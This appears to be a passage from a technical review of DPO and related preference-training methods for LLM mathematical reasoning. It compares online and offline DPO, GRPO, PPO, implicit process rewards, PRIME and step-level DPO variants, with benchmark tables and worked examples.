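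| | MATH500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

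Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the best gain on MATH500. Updating the generator every 100 steps was enough to achieve the rest of that gain, and updating it more often brought no further benefit. The gap between offline DPO and the other methods is well outside the standard errors on MATH500 and NuminaMath but not on AMC23. The last four rows differ too little to be ranked. The standard errors cover variation in the answers sampled for the test, but not variation between training runs.

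GRPO's score on MATH500 also depended on how many answers it compared per problem. It was 55.7% with four answers, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. Forming every possible pair of correct and incorrect solutions did not noticeably improve DPO, nor did adding the GRPO loss. An NLL term did not help either, and the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions hardly fell in these runs.

The mathematics results do not isolate the effect of fresh answers, because the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model together with the generator, while the offline run kept it fixed. The instruction-following experiments isolate this effect better, because every run kept the reference model fixed. However, they used a learned reward model, Athene-RM-8B. DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each of 1,000 user requests, and GRPO used the scores directly. The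 table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, each with two judges.

| | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s$ = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
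| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The standard errors in the first column are between 1.0 and 1.5 points, so the offline run is far behind. Part of its deficit may come from repetition, since 1,500 updates at 32 requests each go through the 1,000 requests 48 times, and the offline run used the same answers each time. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the effect by choosing the checkpoint that performed best on separate requests.

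Training on chat or mathematics alone did little for the other. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both at once gave a MATH500 score of 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from mathematics alone, and slightly better chat scores than training on chat alone.

### Shorter answers, falling entropy and sudden divergence

Fresh data made training less predictable. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during online DPO on mathematics, the answers became extremely short and accuracy fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so the preferred answer in a pair tended to be the shorter one. The model learned to write shorter answers, and each new batch of pairs was built from these. They suspect that the model's tendency to write either very short or very long answers contributed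 to the collapse.

Updating the reference model prevented answers from getting shorter, and they then grew gradually longer. This is surprising, because a fixed reference model should hold the policy closer to its starting point. On chat, the problem was instead that answers grew longer because the reward model favoured length.

The policy's entropy also fell sharply on mathematics, in both DPO and GRPO. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Low entropy is a particular problem for preference training, because a model that writes nearly the same solution every time rarely produces both a correct and an incorrect one. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for entropy to the objective, but could not keep it stable. Offline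 DPO showed no such fall, but they measured entropy on the generated answers, which in that case came from the original model, so the offline policy's entropy could have fallen unnoticed.

DPO runs also diverged suddenly and often, though less often with a larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size plus epsilon. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ and an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves by 99% of the learning rate, almost as far as it would with a large gradient. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁴, it moves by only 1%. A larger epsilon therefore reduces noisy updates when gradients are close to zero, as they are in DPO once the policy separates most pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for mathematics. The larger epsilon slows training, but a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can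 compensate.

### The earlier comparison with PPO

A year earlier, the evidence had looked much worse for DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. It also proved that any policy PPO finds with a learned reward model minimises the DPO loss too, but that PPO would never find some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. The paper's counterexample works like policy B above and puts 90% of the probability on an answer that appears in no preference pair.

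Their safety experiment shows how much the source of the answers can matter. After offline DPO on preference data that differed from what the model had been trained to write, 55.4% of Llama 2 7B's responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers, labelled by a learned reward model, then raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached a similar 99.5%, but its responses were much more helpful.

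For programming, the dataset's tests determined which programs were correct. The table shows the results for Code Llama 34B. The APPS figures are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, which were screened with the public tests before ten were submitted.

| | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
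|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| Offline DPO | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

Offline DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset rather than the model's own. After one pass through them, the model wrote mostly meaningless code. Iterative DPO used the model's own programs, but the model still performed worse than it had after SFT. The age of the data alone cannot easily explain this. On APPS, the model wrote only five programs per problem, and when all five failed, Xu and colleagues took the correct program from the dataset. The chosen programs for the hardest problems were therefore often ones the model was unlikely to write.

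PPO needed careful tuning. With its original settings, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, about half as many as iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages (the estimates of how much better an answer was than expected), using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised this to 44.4%. At 7 billion parameters, even the tuned version did no better than SFT on APPS.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the data far more often, used only the model's own solutions and tested mathematics rather than programming. Neither study shows whether their online DPO would also work on code, or whether programming is harder for DPO for some other reason.

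### Larger models and longer reasoning

Lanchantin and colleagues trained a single starting model and limited answers to 2,048 tokens. They showed that DPO can match GRPO and that the generator need not be updated at every step. Because they tested only one model, their experiments don't show whether either finding holds for a larger model, or for one that already solves most problems and so produces few sets containing both correct and incorrect answers.

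It also does not show that $s$ = 100 would update the generator often enough for long chains of thought. Suppose the log-probability of each token shifts by 0.001 in the same direction between two updates. The probability of a 2,000-token answer then changes by a factor of about 7, and that of a 20,000-token answer by a factor of nearly 500 million. Old answers could therefore become unrepresentative much sooner when the reasoning is long, unless the shifts mostly cancel out.

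Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. On GSM8K, a form of GRPO scored 58.0% and offline DPO 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but DPO was ahead by 1.5 points at 0.5 billion. On MATH, five methods trained at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another, with GRPO fourth. All the training problems came from GSM8K, and Li attributes much of the GSM8K difference to learning the expected answer format. Li ran no online methods on the 3-billion and 7-billion models, so the comparison doesn't show whether fresh data keeps its advantage at larger sizes. Among the offline methods, SimPO moved from last place to first at 7 billion parameters.

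A benchmark may show little difference between methods when the starting model is already strong. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the starting model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, DPO 94.2% and online GRPO 93.7%. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, the starting model solved five, DPO four and online GRPO six. Training on fixed data with GRPO's loss lowered the GSM8K score to 87.3%, so DPO worked better on fixed data in this case. However, DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller and far fewer examples, which could account for the difference.

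The best case for fixed data in long reasoning comes from a method without preference pairs. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They generated the data once, before this stage of training, by sampling eight answers from the model for each of 6,068 hard problems. They then removed problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, which left about 30,000 answers. Their loss raises the geometric mean of the token probabilities in correct answers and lowers it in incorrect ones.

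Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one and a half problems for 2024 and less than half a problem for 2025. Answers on AIME 2025 also grew from about 26,000 to 40,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues describe their method as more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they report no GRPO run on the same model. Their result shows that old answers can still improve a strong reasoning model, but it doesn't show whether fresh ones would have done better. They expect fixed data to limit a model to roughly the quality of the best stored answers, and recommend it mainly for refining models that already perform well.

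## Reading rewards and values from the trained model

DPO compares whole answers, but an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too. An implicit reward can therefore be computed for each token from the trained model. Researchers have used these token-level rewards to guide search, rank solutions and look for faulty reasoning steps, but they disagree about how far to trust them.

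### Text as a series of decisions

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, which is then added to the state. Every action has a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. If a program checks the solution, this reward is zero for every token before the last.

The value function $V^*(s)$ is the highest total that any policy can expect from a state onwards, counting future rewards minus the KL penalty. It is zero once the answer has ended. The Q-function measures the worth of one particular next token:

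$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The middle term is the reference model's part of the KL penalty. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives the best policy and the value function in terms of $Q^*$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It gives each possible next token a raw score, the logit $\ell(s,a)$, and the token's probability is $e^{\ell(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all tokens. The formulas match if $Q^*$ is β times the logit and $V^*$ is β times the logarithm of that sum. Every language model is therefore the best policy for some reward function, though not necessarily a sensible one. (Adding the same constant to all the logits in a state changes $Q^*$ and $V^*$ but not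 the probabilities.)

Taking the logarithm of the best policy and substituting the definition of $Q^*$ gives the implicit reward of a single token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

It is the token's own reward plus the change in value that the token brings about. When one adds these up over an answer of $T$ tokens, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

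$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0)$$

Both answers in a preference pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels and the DPO loss is unchanged. This term was $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the original derivation.

For example, suppose a model starts a problem by either writing an equation or guessing, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. It finishes correctly 80% of the time after the equation and 20% of the time after the guess. The reward is 1 for a correct finish and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. If each of these choices is a single token, the best policy has the following implicit rewards.

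| | First token | Last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, correct | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.38 |
| Equation, wrong | +0.24 | −0.86 | −0.62 |
| Guess, correct | −0.32 | +0.70 | +0.38 |
| Guess, wrong | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

The equation raises the value from 0.62 to 0.86, so it gets credit before there is any reward. The totals for correct and wrong answers still differ by exactly 1, however the answer began.

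Rafailov and colleagues prove that such log-ratios can represent any per-token reward function, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. Whether training finds the right one depends on the data. In an informal test, they took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. A DPO model trained only on comparisons of whole summaries gave the altered words low rewards, while the rewards for most other words barely changed. This is encouraging, but it is only a hand-picked example.

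### Searching for likely text

A search program can try several continuations and keep the best. To judge an unfinished text, it would normally need a reward model for the tokens so far and a value model for what is still to come. The same telescoping shows that the best policy can replace both. For any continuation of $K+1$ tokens,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[ r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) \big] + V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

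The search should maximise the left side. On the right, $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for every continuation, so the best continuation is the most probable one under $\pi^*$.

This requires the trained policy to be the best one for the reward people actually care about. If it isn't, the search maximises whatever reward the policy encodes, including its mistakes. In the earlier example of a policy that misreads a question 69% of the time, a search for the most likely answer would return the misreading every time.

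Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia 2.8B, using beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the human-preferred summaries for 256 posts. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam, about as much as other researchers had gained with a separate value model. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher.

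They interpret the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward. That may not explain the length of the summaries, because every extra token lowers a text's total log-probability, so a search based only on likelihood should favour short ones. Many beam search programs divide the total by the text's length, which could have contributed to the longer summaries.

### Scoring reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Training a process reward model takes a lot of work because every step needs a label. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method, labels a step by sampling eight continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. A ten-step solution therefore requires 80 continuations.

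Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that the labels for finished solutions can be enough. They trained a language model $\pi_\theta$ so that its implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(y)$ separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, then added up the log-ratios only as far as token $t$:

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[ e^{\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta} \,\Big|\, y_{\le t} \Big]$$

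The average on the right is over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The equation holds because the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the remaining text, averaged over the reference model's continuations, is always 1. A step's reward is the change in $q_t$ over that step.

This result holds for any training loss and, unlike the argument about search, doesn't assume an optimal policy. The quantity $q_t$ lies between the average and the maximum reward of the possible endings. After the equation in the example above, the average is 0.18, the maximum is 0.38 and $q_t$ is 0.24. But these are the model's own rewards, so if it misjudges finished solutions, the error carries over to the steps through $q_t$.

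Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They then had the trained model choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, judging each solution by its worst step. The solutions came from three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, whose accuracies averaged 39.1% without selection. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions and the trained model's accuracy when it solved the problems itself. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifying single solutions as correct or incorrect.

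| Loss used to train the scorer | Choosing among solutions (%) | Solving alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% on the same data and needed about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the DPO scorer. The untrained model, which ranked solutions by the probability it assigned them, was already fairly good, so DPO added less than five points and KTO added none.

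The last column is more surprising, because the DPO model was the best at scoring responses even though it had lost almost half of its accuracy and was the worst at solving problems. Scoring depends on the gaps between log-ratios, which likelihood displacement does not necessarily reduce.

### PRIME: a scorer that trains alongside the policy

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought these step rewards into reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one model: the policy, the scorer $\pi_\phi$ and a frozen reference model. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems and a program marks each one with $R$ = 1 or 0 (for code, the share of tests passed). PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard and updates the scorer with the loss

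$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[ R \log \sigma(\hat r_\phi(y)) + (1-R) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r_\phi(y))\big) \big]$$

The policy then learns from an advantage for every token. Apart from an optional discount on later tokens, the advantage of token $t$ in solution $i$ is

$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \big( \hat r_\phi(y^i_s) - b_i \big) + \big( R_i - \bar R_{-i} \big)$$

where $b_i$ is the average implicit token reward in the other solutions to the same problem and $\bar R_{-i}$ is their average mark. If one solution in four is correct, the second bracket is 1 for that solution and −0.33 for the others. The sum distinguishes between tokens within a solution, which the mark alone cannot do. At the start, the scorer equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and only the marks count.

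Cui and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 steps of training with PRIME, the model averaged 41.0%, compared with 36.9% when trained with the same algorithm on the marks alone. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, but each step took 28% longer, so training time fell by about half. Adding PRIME to GRPO produced a smaller gain, from 36.1% to 37.8%.

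Cui and colleagues found that the scorer needed updating to stay accurate as the policy changed. A scorer trained on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen became less accurate, whereas scorers updated on fresh solutions became more accurate. The scorer also worked less well as a value model, which sets a baseline for the rewards, than as a source of rewards (36.6% against 39.4% with PPO).

Strictly speaking, PRIME does use a reward model. It needs no step labels and no separate reward-modelling stage, but it trains a second network to score solutions, and updating that network takes about 22% of each training step. The scorer of Yuan and colleagues is also a separate reward model, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classes implicit scorers as process reward models. Beam search on a DPO policy, by contrast, requires no other network to be trained, because the policy supplies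 the scores.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

An explicit reward model can start from the same language model as DPO and use the same pairs and loss, differing only in that it computes the reward with an extra output layer. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this type of model with DPO's implicit one on chat, instruction-following and summarisation data. The two were equally accurate at picking the preferred answer on the training dataset's own test set. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

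The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label the new answers. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit labels but only to 11.1% with implicit ones. Lin and colleagues did not test reasoning.

The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. With β = 0.1, raising a correct solution's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ adds 0.23 to its reward, though the model will still practically never write it. For this reason, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject the explanation that implicit reward models do poorly because they have to learn to write good answers, which is harder than judging them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct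 Preference Optimization* makes an argument similar to the one they reject.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this on the task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. An implicit reward model recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than an explicit one (98.0%), but never generated one. The scorers of Yuan and colleagues also judge answers better than they generate them, though the gap is smaller. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating answers may still explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained through a reward model.

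Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model computes the reward from a hidden vector that represents the whole answer's meaning fairly well, so what it learns about one answer also applies to paraphrases. DPO instead changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a model learns to prefer "Yes" to "No" by changing only its last layer. The logits of "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same and their probabilities change by a common factor, so the model has learned nothing about which of those two is better. In longer answers, training can even work against paraphrases of the preferred answer, since raising the probability of one word lowers that of others that would fit in the same place.

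Razin and colleagues tested this with four hand-written answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both types of reward model ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%, far below chance. They then trained both types on larger datasets, starting from six language models. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

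| Training data | Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row matters most for reasoning. The implicit model was nearly perfect on its own dataset but did little better than chance on mathematics from elsewhere. However, implicit models trained on chat were about ten points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code, so implicit models are not worse under every kind of shift. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

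PRIME and *TPO* address distribution shift in different ways. PRIME updates the scorer on the current policy's solutions, so the solutions it scores stay similar to those it was trained on. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) changes the DPO loss to prepare the model for unfavourable shifts in the prompts, the preferences and the mix of groups in the data.

### Whether the credit reaches the right step

A scorer can rank finished solutions well and still credit the wrong steps. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the training loss depends only on a solution's total reward, so the loss is the same whether a total of 3 comes from the decisive step or from a formatting phrase that correct solutions tend to contain. Yuan and colleagues' formula doesn't rule this out. It makes the step scores consistent with the model's rewards for all possible endings, but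 training checks those rewards on only a few endings.

PRIME also sums the rewards of all remaining tokens, which can compound such errors, and a policy can learn to exploit steps whose scores are too high. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that responds to this weakness.

Gao and colleagues measured the problem on ProcessBench, where a scorer has to locate the faulty step in solutions that look different from those in training. With Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO scorer achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 27.8, the cross-entropy scorer 25.4, and an explicit token-level reward model 38.2. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were much closer, at 42.4, 42.2 and 45.3 respectively.

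Their remedy is to train the score of every unfinished solution, not just the total. They divide the sum of log-ratios up to token $t$ by $t$:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

The loss pushes $\bar v_t$ above a margin at every token of a correct solution and below minus that margin at every token of an incorrect one. An early step that occurs in both kinds of solution is pushed in both directions, so its score should settle according to how often it leads to success. Training with this loss raised the ProcessBench score to 39.1 for the small model and 45.6 for the large one. The large model hardly improved at choosing among finished solutions in the familiar format, going from 46.7% to 46.8%.

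Gao and colleagues also used these scorers in reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO with a checker only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| GRPO with DPO's implicit reward added | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
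| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with scores for unfinished solutions added | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

PRIME beat plain GRPO by less than a point on the Qwen models and fell slightly behind it on the Llama models. These results are weaker than the four-point gain Cui and colleagues reported, but not far from the 1.7 points they found with GRPO. The new scorer did best on all four models, though it beat plain GRPO by only 0.1 points on the largest Llama. It learns to predict from an unfinished solution whether the answer will be correct, so it is effectively a value model with a different output layer.

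## Preferences between single reasoning steps and tokens

A scorer or policy trained only on whole solutions can credit the wrong steps. A preference pair records which solution is wrong but not where it goes wrong. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) observed in *Step-DPO* that most incorrect solutions to mathematics problems begin with correct steps and contain their first mistake partway through. The DPO loss lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including those correct steps.

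If both solutions begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel. But two attempts often phrase the same correct step differently, and then training makes the rejected wording less likely. Many steps after the mistake are also valid except that they carry a wrong number forward.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, points out that a chosen solution, though correct, can also include an unlikely token that made success less likely. DPO raises that token's probability along with the rest, and raises it strongly because unlikely tokens have larger gradients.

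### Step-DPO: replacing the first wrong step

Step-DPO needs problems with known answers and a model that writes numbered steps. Take this problem: pens cost 3 euros each, and Anna buys 12 with a voucher for 5 euros off. How much change does she get from a 50-euro note? The model writes 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 + 5 = 41, then 50 − 41 = 9. The right answer is 19. Step-DPO turns this attempt into a preference pair as follows:

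1. A program compares 9 with 19 and keeps the solution as an error.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first mistake, which is step 2.
3. The model receives the problem and step 1 and writes several new continuations. The program keeps those that end in 19.
4. The first step of one of these, 36 − 5 = 31, becomes the chosen step, and 36 + 5 = 41 becomes the rejected one. A person or GPT-4 can remove chosen steps that are wrong despite the correct final answer.

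The loss is DPO's, with the earlier steps $s_{<k}$ added to the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})} \right) \right]$$

Suppose training raises the probability of the correct step from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of the wrong step from 0.3 to 0.1. With β = 0.4, the margin is 0.4 × (0.69 + 1.10) = 0.72, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. Step 1 is part of the prompt and step 3 is in neither answer, so the loss does not directly lower the probability of either.

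The chosen step doesn't always repair the operation that went wrong in the rejected step. In an example from Lai and colleagues, the model has to find a positive number equivalent to −2505 modulo 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides by 12 and corrects the remainder, so this pair also favours one method over another.

Lai and colleagues built 10,000 pairs and used 5,000 for a direct comparison with DPO. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

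| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 54.8 | 61.7 |
| DPO | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Step-DPO | 55.8 | 64.1 |

Step-DPO's lead is about 40 of the 5,000 test problems for the small model and 80 for the large one. Trained on all the pairs, the large model reached 64.7%. Lai and colleagues suspect that larger models have more ability left to draw out after SFT.

The source of the chosen step also mattered. The small model reached only 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrections. Lai and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's wording, to which the small model assigns low probability and which it has trouble learning. *CPL* (2024) argues that looking for the first error may give accurate preferences but explores too few of the possible ways to solve a problem.

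### Errors in the step labels

A judge can place the first mistake too early or too late. If GPT-4 wrongly flags step 1 in the pen problem, the correct calculation 12 × 3 = 36 becomes the rejected step, and a rewording of it may become the chosen one. If GPT-4 misses the mistake in step 2, the prompt includes the wrong total of 41, and a continuation can reach 19 only by correcting the total or by luck. Such misses may be common with weaker judges, since Rao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B overlooked most of the faulty solutions that human experts identified.

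Math-Shepherd labels a step by completing the solution from it repeatedly and measuring how often the completions succeed, without relying on a judge's opinion. For a Step-DPO baseline, Mohsin and colleagues labelled each step using eight completions and trained a scorer on the labels.

Judging a step by eight completions leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose a step is sound and the model succeeds from it 90% of the time. A rule that all eight completions must succeed would reject this step 57% of the time. A rule that requires only one success would accept a bad step 57% of the time if the model succeeds from it 10% of the time. The estimate also depends on the model, because a weak model may fail after a good step.

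### Step-Controlled DPO: errors after a chosen point

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, work in the opposite direction, starting with a correct solution. They cut it after a random step and have the model continue from there at a raised sampling temperature until it produces a wrong answer. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because starting high can produce garbled text. The loss covers only the text after the cut, with the rest of the correct solution as the chosen answer and the new continuation as the rejected one.

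The method doesn't need a judge to find the error, but it assumes that the original steps are correct. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps in 87 solutions and found two errors. These steps were far more accurate than the labels on hard problems that Rao and colleagues examined. However, the solutions used Python for calculations, and the model had already been trained with SFT on the same problems, so the low error rate may not carry over to harder problems.

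The cut also doesn't locate the mistake exactly, because the first steps after it may still be correct. Sampling at a high temperature may cause mistakes the model would rarely make otherwise.

Lu and colleagues mixed about 18,000 of these pairs with 12,000 ordinary ones and compared the result with DPO on about 30,000 ordinary pairs. Step-Controlled DPO scored higher than DPO on all four models tested, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on GSM8K and 0.3 to 2.2 on MATH. For one model, adding ordinary pairs had made DPO worse, and Step-Controlled DPO led DPO trained on the smaller set by only 0.4 points on MATH.

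### Full-Step-DPO: weighting every step

*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) kept whole solutions but gave each step its own weight. Xu and colleagues first trained a step scorer on 32 solutions per problem, labelling each step correct or incorrect according to whether the whole solution was correct. These labels are crude, but a sound step that appears in many solutions should get a score that reflects how often it leads to success. More careful labelling by repeated completion changed accuracy by only about a point when they used the scorer to choose among finished solutions.

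They then paired the four correct solutions with the highest average scores and the four incorrect ones with the lowest, giving 16 pairs per problem. In the DPO gradient, step $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

If the scorer gives the three steps of the wrong pen solution 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.26, 0.36 and 0.38 with $\gamma$ = 0.5, the value used in training. The correct first step still loses probability, but less strongly. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can weigh more than 1.65 times as much as another in the same solution.

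The weights add up to 1, so the method also averages over steps, whereas DPO sums over them. Xu and colleagues describe $\gamma$ = 0 as ordinary DPO, but the method would still average over steps at that setting, which may explain part of the improvement.

The table shows their results on MATH in percent.

| | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeekMath-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 28.2 | 32.6 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
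| DPO | 24.8 | 23.4 | 51.7 | 20.0 |
| Step-DPO | 28.9 | 31.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO | 30.5 | 35.0 | 53.2 | 55.4 |

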